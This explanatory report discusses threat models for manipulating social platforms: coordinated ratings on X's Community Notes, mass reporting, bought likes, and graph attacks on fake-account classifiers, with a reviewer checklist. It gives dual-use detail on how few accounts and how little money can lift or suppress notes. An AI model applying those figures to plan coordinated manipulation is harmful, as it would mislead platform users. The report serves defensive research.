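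For each note less than two weeks old, the researchers estimated how many coordinated ratings would lift its score above 0.40. They made one estimate for an attacker who could imitate only the range of viewpoints that fake accounts had achieved in a separate simulation, and another for an attacker who could imitate the wider range found among real users. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

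| Notes with a starting score below | Range achieved by simulated accounts | Wider range of real users |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (X's "not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Up to 10.7 per cent of lower-quality notes could pass the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. For a bot-only attacker, 7.0 per cent is the better estimate, because it assumes only what the simulated accounts could do. "Lower-quality" means a score below the median, and some of those notes may be accurate but short of support, so neither figure is the share of false notes that an attacker could get published. The worst notes were much harder to push past the threshold, and none of those below X's "not helpful" threshold passed with fewer than ten ratings.

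A few ratings could also push many published notes back below the threshold. In some cases a "not helpful" rating raises a note's score, so a reviewer can't measure an attack by counting the ratings for and against a note.

All these results are for the matrix factorisation alone. X also has safeguards that check for accounts that rate the same notes suspiciously often, recalculate scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and require a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side. The study also leaves out how honest contributors would respond. A bad note that becomes public attracts more ratings and may soon be hidden again. However, the true minimum could be lower than the study found, because its method adds one rating at a time and may miss a smaller combination.

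Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten ratings would cost an attacker \$30.50, almost all of it for a month's service on ten phone numbers at \$3 each. This is probably too low even for the core algorithm. Keeping the numbers for the whole six-month wait would cost \$180. The estimate also leaves out the work of giving each account a rating history. At the study's own price per rating, that work could cost more than everything the estimate includes.

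### A share of all raters or a count on one note

An attacker needs about 20 per cent of all raters according to one study, but possibly fewer than ten raters according to the other. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) count about 1.3 million people who had rated at least one note on X by December 2025, so 20 per cent would be about 260,000 accounts.

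| Budget | Accounts on X | Result in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all raters | 260,000 | Suppresses all helpful notes on one side |
| 5% of all raters | 65,000 | Suppresses 90% of them in the most favourable conditions |
| Fewer than 10 ratings on one note | Fewer than 10 | Lifts one vulnerable note over the threshold, without the other safeguards |

Five per cent of X's 1.3 million raters would be 65,000 accounts, far more than the 1,000 to 10,000 standing accounts that one operation might plausibly hold. Many of those raters have stopped rating, but 5 per cent of the 412,381 fairly active raters of political notes in Goyal and colleagues' six-month sample would still be about 20,600. Smaller programmes are more exposed. TikTok reported more than 80,000 contributors in July 2025, and 5 per cent of those would be about 4,000.

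The number of ratings per note differs much less between the two attacks. In the simulation, a note had 92 ratings on average, so when 20 per cent of raters were bad, about 18 of those ratings came from bad raters. The attacker needed 2,150 accounts to reach that number because the simulation spread raters over the notes at random. On X, contributors can choose what to rate, so an attacker targeting one note could have every account rate it. The 20 per cent result therefore applies to an attack on a whole side of the debate and is not the minimum needed to suppress one note.

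Goyal and colleagues took real ratings from May to October 2024 and added coordinated "not helpful" ratings to good notes that already had at least 200 ratings. In the smallest test, 996 raters, or 0.24 per cent of the total, attacked 965 notes with about ten ratings each. The notes' scores moved by about 0.3 standard deviations. The study measured scores but not publication, so it doesn't show how many notes would have disappeared. The attackers were existing contributors with at least 50 past ratings, so they count as hijacked or hired accounts in this report.

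An attacker's share of raters can also differ greatly from its share of ratings. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20 per cent of raters supply about 80 per cent of the ratings on X. When they reran the published algorithm without some of the most active raters, they found that whether a note appears often depends on a few dozen people. Researchers who give the attacker "1 per cent of raters" should therefore specify whether those raters are as active as the average contributor or as the busiest ones.

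A clear threat model for a rating system states how many eligible accounts the attacker has, how many targets they rate, how many ratings each target gets and how much time the attacker has. Ten accounts can give 1,000 ratings by all rating the same 100 notes, but this repeated overlap makes them easier for X to detect. Multiplying the result for one note by 100 therefore overstates what ten accounts can do.

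### The filter X deployed

Selvam and colleagues' attack works only if the attacker can choose which notes to rate. X already asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". The new filter, population sample filtering, calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone. If the second score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note as helpful.

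An attacker's accounts can still rate any note, but most of their ratings won't count towards the second score. If X asked a random 1 per cent of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into that score. That means 1,000 accounts instead of ten, at an estimated cost of about \$3,000 instead of about \$30. A well-funded attacker could still manage this, but assuming that 1,000 accounts have all survived six months and gained admission is a much stronger assumption than assuming that ten have.

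X deployed the filter before the study appeared and included it in the published code. The evidence that it helps comes from the cost model, not from a measured fall in manipulation on the live platform, and the 1 per cent is an example rather than X's actual rate. A threat model for X today should include the filter, but it shouldn't treat the hundredfold increase as an experimental result.

The filter can keep a suspicious note from appearing but, as Selvam and colleagues describe it, can't restore a good note that attackers have marked down. The suppression that Truong and colleagues simulated therefore requires a different defence.

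Goyal and colleagues propose a scoring method that gives less weight to raters whose ratings give little information about a note's quality. In their tests, it reduced the squared change in attacked notes' scores by 8 to 39 per cent. The reduction was smallest in the smallest attack, which was the closest to what a bot-only attacker could manage.

### Followers who suppress notes on request

The clearest field evidence of coordinated suppression involves real people. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes how Shadow of Ezra, an X account with a Telegram channel of more than 160,000 subscribers, asked those subscribers to rate a note on one of its posts as not helpful. The post made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note became public about three hours after the post and lost its "helpful" status after about 24 hours. CJR found at least twenty other cases in which this or another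 channel made similar requests.

These subscribers count as hired accounts here, since the definition includes people recruited without pay. They already have things a bot-only attacker has to build up, including old accounts and ordinary rating histories. But a channel owner can't make them act, and only those in the programme can rate a note. The case doesn't prove that the request removed the note, because notes can also lose their status when further honest ratings come in. A study could still use the case to justify a group of recruited raters, as long as it doesn't present them as bots.

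### Reports lead to a decision

A bot can report a post as easily as it can rate a note, but the platform, not the attacker, decides what happens after a report. X lets anyone report a note that breaks its rules, and lets the author of a post request an additional review of a note on it. X also says it won't remove a post with a note unless the post breaks X's rules, so an attacker can't delete a post just by getting a hostile note published on it.

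The effect of mass reporting depends on how the platform uses the reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reports only send a post to a reviewer, who wrongly removes 2 per cent of innocent posts. An attacker who gets 100 posts reviewed would remove about two of them, and extra reports on the same posts would add nothing unless they led to new reviews or influenced the reviewer. If software instead hides any post after 50 reports, 50 accounts could hide all 100 posts, at least until someone reversed the decision. Both could matter on a platform such as Reddit, which combines software with human review.

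In the experiments described earlier, platforms didn't always act on reports. Most of the fake accounts that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported were still there five days later, although user reports got some of the 2011 Facebook bots blocked. But all those reports were about fake accounts, and a platform may respond differently to false reports about real users.

A study of mass reporting should therefore assume that a fixed number of reports removes a post only if it has evidence for that number on the platform being studied. Without that evidence, it can test both versions of the example and report how much the results differ. It should also cover what happens on appeal, because a post restored after an hour may have lost little of its audience, or nearly all of it if the topic was breaking news.

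### Bought likes and the order of a feed

Many platforms use likes, comments and shares to decide which posts to show first, so an attacker may be able to move a post up by buying them. *Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Likes on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and Stærk-Østergaard, 2023) reports a test of this on Twitter in April 2022. One hundred likes, bought for \$3.85, put a tweet from an account with almost no followers at the top of the "Top" feed for #dkpol, the main hashtag for Danish politics, where it stayed for several hours.

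As with notes, the number of accounts mattered more than their share of all users. A hundred accounts are a negligible part of Twitter, but they can outnumber the people who like a typical post in a small feed. If the leading post has 40 likes, 100 bought likes may be decisive, but they would make almost no difference against a post with 40,000. A threat model should therefore compare the attacker's likes with those of the posts competing for the same position.

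The experiment was a single purchase more than four years ago. The researchers viewed the feed either logged out or with a new profile, so they didn't test what regular users saw in their personalised feeds. They measured the tweet's position, not how many people read it. X may also weigh likes differently now. In June 2025, CJR, citing Axios, reported that X was testing a way to highlight posts that are popular among people who normally disagree. If X used such a rule for ranking, 100 likes from similar accounts would probably count for less.

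The more recent studies described earlier only partly answer the question. The engagement that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought often lasted long enough to affect a ranking, but that doesn't show that it did. The coordinated bursts on Moltbook may have followed a post's visibility instead of causing it. To measure the effect of bought likes directly, researchers could publish similar harmless posts, buy likes for a random half of them with the platform's permission, and compare how many real users each half reaches.

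## Justify the threat model and report it

Many published studies give the attacker powers that fake accounts alone don't provide. Researchers sometimes do this on purpose, and whether the choice is justified depends on what they claim to have shown.

### The case for an impossibly strong attacker

Suppose a researcher proves that nobody who changes up to 100 links, of any kind, can make a classifier mislabel more than 2 per cent of accounts. An attacker who can change only some of those links can't do any more damage. Let $R$ be the set of attacks open to a real attacker, $M$ the set that the study allows, and $h(a)$ the harm that attack $a$ does. Then

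$$\max_{a \in R} h(a) \le \max_{a \in M} h(a) \qquad \text{if } R \subseteq M$$

The researcher doesn't have to estimate how many bots exist or who follows them, as long as $M$ includes everything the real attacker can do.

A guarantee of this kind also still holds when a platform changes its rules. X tightened its limits on outside software three times between August 2025 and April 2026, and a threat model based on those limits would have needed revising each time.

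Testing only against weak attackers can also make a bad defence look good. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences against altered inputs. Attackers often find damaging alterations by following the classifier's gradient, which shows how its output responds to small changes in the input. Some defences merely made the gradient useless to standard attacks. New attacks designed for such defences got past seven of the nine that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year.

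### Where the upper bound fails

The inequality doesn't help if the real attacker can do something that the study's attacker can't. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a stop sign. Researchers often imagined an attacker who makes tiny changes to the sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but a real attacker could knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would have to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing example.

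They also tested the best available defence against small changes to images of handwritten digits. It failed every time when they changed the background freely but left the digit readable. Opening a new account is the social-network equivalent of knocking over the sign, and the guarantee in *AuditVotes* doesn't cover it.

A bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose a classifier labels an account genuine if at least five accounts more than a year old follow it, and Ana has exactly five such followers. An attacker who can delete any link needs only one deletion to get her labeled fake, so a worst-case guarantee can't certify her label against even one change. But an attacker who has only new bots can't remove her followers, so she keeps her label no matter how many bots the attacker adds.

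Experiments test only some of the attacks in $M$, so they can give a lower bound on the worst harm but not an upper bound. BoCloak, for example, fooled its detector more often within platform limits than PR-BCD did without them. An attacker without limits could also have used BoCloak's attack, so PR-BCD's success rate was not an upper bound. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a defence appears to do better against a strictly stronger attacker, and treat it as a sign of an incomplete test.

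### What a defence costs when nobody attacks

Many defences increase errors on ordinary data. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker who changes nothing and hopes for a mistake. If a defence raises a detector's miss rate for ordinary bots from 5 to 8 per cent, the operator of 1,000 unaltered bots can expect 80 to pass instead of 50.

Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by $\Delta_a$ when there is no attack and raises it by $\Delta_r$ under attack. If all errors are equally bad, the defence is worthwhile only if the share of cases under attack, $p$, satisfies

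$$p > \frac{\Delta_a}{\Delta_a + \Delta_r}$$

In an invented example, a defence lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points on ordinary cases and raises it by 27 points on attacked ones. It reduces total errors only if more than 10 per cent of cases are attacks. The break-even share was 7.1 per cent for one image defence in a published comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce. Meta estimates that fake accounts make up 4 to 5 per cent of Facebook's daily users, and most of their operators probably don't run optimised attacks. A defence could still be worthwhile below the break-even share if missing a bot does much more harm than flagging a real person.

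Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on the paper about how much ordinary errors matter. He argues that whether an attacker can easily find and repeat errors matters more for security. He would weight accuracy with and without an attacker by how likely each situation is. He also defends research on small changes as basic science that may later help security. This is a good reason to study an unrealistic attacker, but it doesn't justify presenting that attacker as a threat to a platform.

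### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook filters spam in four layers, which look in turn for automation, fake or stolen accounts, abnormal activity and forbidden content. An attacker has to get past all four, and usually can't tell which one blocked a failed attempt. One author works at Meta, so the description is well informed, although outsiders can't easily check it. The description implies that fooling a single graph classifier isn't enough to beat the platform.

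Simple tricks can defeat even a complex system. Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that a commercial detector had been uncertain about in July 2022, stopping once they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool it. The pages used tricks such as blurred or cropped logos and altered company names, and none clearly relied on gradients. However, the sample leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have been uncertain about it. The study is therefore better evidence that simple tricks are common than that sophisticated ones are absent.

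*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that gradient attacks are impractical against software that detects network intrusions, and that most defences against them have large drawbacks and little benefit. It relies partly on earlier work by Apruzzese, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Counting an attacker's actions can also give a misleading idea of the effort involved. In a 2021 contest to fool phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed entrant 608. But the winning team had two people and finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see how others did, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences and found that 27 per cent did not mention costs. According to their conference slides, only three gave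 a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Only 4.1 per cent reported that outsiders could both inspect their model and submit inputs to it, while 34.6 per cent reported that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could inspect the model. All six types of attack studied were possible in some real settings, but research often overstated what the attacker could do. For example, 13 of 16 papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, but fewer than 11 per cent of respondents took that share of their data from public sources.

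Few of these respondents are likely to work on social networks, where users supply nearly all the data. Even on a social network, an attacker controls only the data its own accounts produce.

### When each side is right

A study must assume an attacker at least as strong as any real one to claim that a defence holds, and no stronger than a real one to claim that an attack would work. An attacker with only bot accounts can't delete friendships between other users, so a study that allows such deletions can't support the claim that an attack would work. It can still support the claim that a defence holds if its attacker can also do everything a real one can.

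Defenders of a system that must last for years, or whose failure could kill people, have good reason to prepare for attackers nobody has seen yet. But a platform that can't afford every defence has to choose which threats to deal with this year, so it needs to know which attackers are realistic and what their attacks would cost.

### A fairer test is not always a more realistic one

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) reran well-known attacks and defences under the same conditions, in more than 453,000 experiments on six datasets. They tuned each classifier before attacking it, repeated the tests on different splits of the data, and chose 50 target nodes per test, including those with the most and the fewest links.

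The choice of targets changed the results greatly. Earlier studies usually followed Nettack's selection, which ignores how many links a target has. On three citation networks, the attacks fooled undefended classifiers on only 5 to 28 per cent of the best-connected targets. Tuning the classifier could also make it look weaker or stronger, and in one case changed an attack's success rate by about 15 per cent on average.

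A simple attack did surprisingly well. It changes links to nodes chosen by their features and number of links, without using gradients or a trained model. On the citation networks, it was the most successful attack in 19 of 45 test-time settings with a defended classifier. With one change per target on Cora, it fooled a classifier protected by the GNNGuard defence 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for Nettack. If a paper reports only its own sophisticated attack, almost any change might therefore have worked as well.

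Results also varied between networks. With one change, Nettack fooled a GCN on 30 per cent of targets in Cora but only 2 per cent in Squirrel, a network whose linked nodes often have different labels. PR-BCD fooled it on 70 per cent of targets in Squirrel. A network in which bots mostly follow real users may resemble Squirrel more than Cora.

On another of these mixed networks, GNNGuard removed every link, and all the attacks had a success rate of zero. The defence is less useful than that rate suggests, because without links the classifier can't learn anything from the network. On the largest dataset, with about 169,000 nodes, only three attacks, including the simple one, finished within the 120-hour limit.

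The benchmark makes comparisons between attacks much fairer, but its attackers are still unrealistic for a social network. They know the training data and labels, and even the single-link change that Ngo and colleagues call realistic may delete a link between other people's nodes. The benchmark also omits attacks tailored to each defence, except for a version of PR-BCD that made little difference. Given what happened to the nine defences in 2018, the low success rates against defended classifiers should not count as proof of safety.

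None of the six datasets is a social network, and the models may not match what platforms use. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* observes that the models at the top of public rankings are seldom deployed.

### Five kinds of justification

The table ranks the justifications that papers offer for their attackers, from weakest to strongest, as evidence of what a real attacker can achieve.

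| Justification | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion, or citing earlier attack papers | An assumption in a proof or worst-case test | Any claim about real attackers |
| Platform rules | Which actions an account can take, and how fast | How many accounts survive, or how people respond |
| Cost data | How much a given sum could buy | Whether the purchase would achieve anything |
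| Recorded operations | That some attacker had this many accounts or this much time | The largest possible attack, since some go undetected |
| Field experiments | How people or a platform responded in known conditions | The same response elsewhere, years later or at a much larger scale |

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) is an example of a paper that asserts its threat model is realistic without justifying it. It says that attackers on social networks often control only a few bot accounts and that this fits its threat model. But its attacker has complete access to the training or test data and can add or remove links, without being limited to what a few bot accounts could do.

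In *RoBCTRL*, Yang and colleagues come closer to justifying their threat model by platform rules. Their attacker can change only links between its own bots and other users, with separate limits on the number of accounts and the number of links. Their assumptions about what the attacker knows are less well justified. The paper says that bot operators can't see the whole network, but its formal model lets them see all posts, profiles and friendships, and some labels.

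Cost data are most useful when a study gives a separate cost for each action. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) notes that some features cost an attacker more to change than others, and that raising a feature can cost a different amount from lowering it. On X, for instance, a bot can lower its follow count in minutes but may need years to raise its account age. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) concludes that detectors should rely on signals that cost more to fake than an attacker can realistically spend. It also warns that a detector with near-perfect test accuracy may still be insecure if evading it costs little.

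A platform's own experience can justify a threat model in which the attacker combines several kinds of account. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes well-funded attackers with skilled full-time staff, compromised accounts and access to global botnets. This supports testing bots and compromised accounts together, but it is not evidence for any particular number of either.

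Researchers using the ranking still need to check that their evidence fits the assumption. Facebook's rules are enough to establish which friendships a bot can end, but finding out how many people accept its friend requests requires an experiment.

### A worked review

Suppose a paper presents a classifier that labels accounts as real or fake, using their profiles and their followers. The test network is a community on X with 50,000 users and 1 million follows. The attacker knows everything about the network and the classifier, and may add or delete any 50,000 follows, which is 5 per cent of the total. The researchers use a published attack designed for a different classifier, and accuracy falls from 94 to 91 per cent. They cite three earlier papers to support the 5 per cent limit and conclude that their classifier is "robust to malicious accounts that change 5 per cent of links".

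A reviewer could ask them to replace this attacker with three separate ones.

| | Bot-only | Bots and three hijacked accounts | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 standing bots, all new to the community | The same bots, plus three members' accounts | Not specified |
| Links | 50 follows per bot, then 400; 0, 5 or 20 real followers per bot | Also up to 400 new follows by each hijacked account, and deletion of its existing ones | Any 50,000, added or deleted |
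| Time | 30 days | 90 minutes for the hijacked accounts | Changes are instant and permanent |
| Knowledge | Public profiles and links around the bots, and which bots X removes | Also whatever the three owners can see | Everything |
| Evidence | X's limits, past takedowns and the 2025 removal data | The SEC timeline, for the length of one takeover | None needed for a proof; no known attacker has this power |

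In the first test, the bot-only attacker makes 50,000 follows, as many as the original budget allows, but all of them come from bots. Keeping 1,000 bots active for 30 days takes about 2,440 accounts, because X removes about 4.8 per cent of them a day and the attacker has to replace about 48 a day. At ten cents per phone verification, this costs \$244. The numbers of real followers are scenarios, because the 2019 experiment measured followers across Twitter, not within one community.

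It is reasonable to assume that this attacker knows little about the detector. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey, also says that researchers can treat a platform's detector as a black box to the attacker.

The three hijacked accounts can make at most 1,200 new follows, only 0.12 per cent of the network's links. But these can be follows from real users to bots, which the bots can't create themselves, so the researchers should report their effect separately. They should run the test once with the new follows left in place and once with the owners undoing them after 90 minutes. They should also explain why they chose three accounts, since the SEC case involved only one.

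After the review, the researchers can still report that this particular attack lowered accuracy by three percentage points. They can also compare the classifier with another one, provided that they tuned both and attacked the same targets. They cannot claim that the classifier is generally robust to changes in 5 per cent of links, even against the unrestricted attacker, because an attack designed for this classifier might do far more damage. To support that claim, they need either a proof or a much stronger test.

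The claim about malicious accounts also fails because the original attacker can't add accounts and its budget of 50,000 changes is too small. At 400 follows each, an ordinary operator's 1,000 bots could make 400,000 follows on their first day, eight times that budget.

Overall accuracy could also hide a successful attack. If the attacker targets 500 accounts and the classifier misclassifies all of them, accuracy across 50,000 users falls by at most one percentage point. The researchers should report how many of the attacker's targets change label.

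Now suppose they prove that no set of 50,000 changes to existing links can push accuracy below 91 per cent. The proof would cover the hijacked accounts and bots already in the network, as long as their combined changes did not exceed 50,000, but not new bots or the 400-follow test. They could then defend a claim that is true but narrower than the one about "malicious accounts".

### A reporting checklist

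A threat model for an attack on a social network should do the following:

1. State the claim, the attacker's goal, and whether the attack changes training data or the input to a finished model.
2. Give the number and age of standing accounts, with bot, hijacked and hired accounts counted separately.
3. List the links and features that each kind of account can change, including the direction of links and whether the attacker can open new accounts.
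4. Limit the actions per account, per target and in total.
5. Say how long the attack lasts and how many accounts the platform removes in that time.
6. Say what the attacker can see and change in each part of the system, and how it gets that access.
7. Give low and high estimates of how many real people respond.
8. Name the evidence for each number, with its date.
9. Report results for an attack designed for these limits and for a simple or random one, on a tuned classifier, with popular accounts among the targets.
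10. List what the model leaves out.

For the sixth item, Apruzzese and colleagues recommend stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each named part, instead of using "white-box" and "black-box". They also recommend specifying whether "access" means reading the part or changing it. For the last item, *MoltGraph*, by Mukherjee and colleagues, is a good example because it lists what it excludes and states that coordinated activity isn't proof of malicious intent.

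A justification is probably weak if the introduction describes bots but the attack edits links between strangers, or if the only support for a budget is that earlier papers used it. Other warning signs are percentages without account numbers and evidence about the wrong quantity, such as a platform's yearly removals used to estimate how many accounts one attacker controls. A reviewer should also be suspicious if the attack does no better than random changes, or if giving the attacker more power makes the attack less successful.
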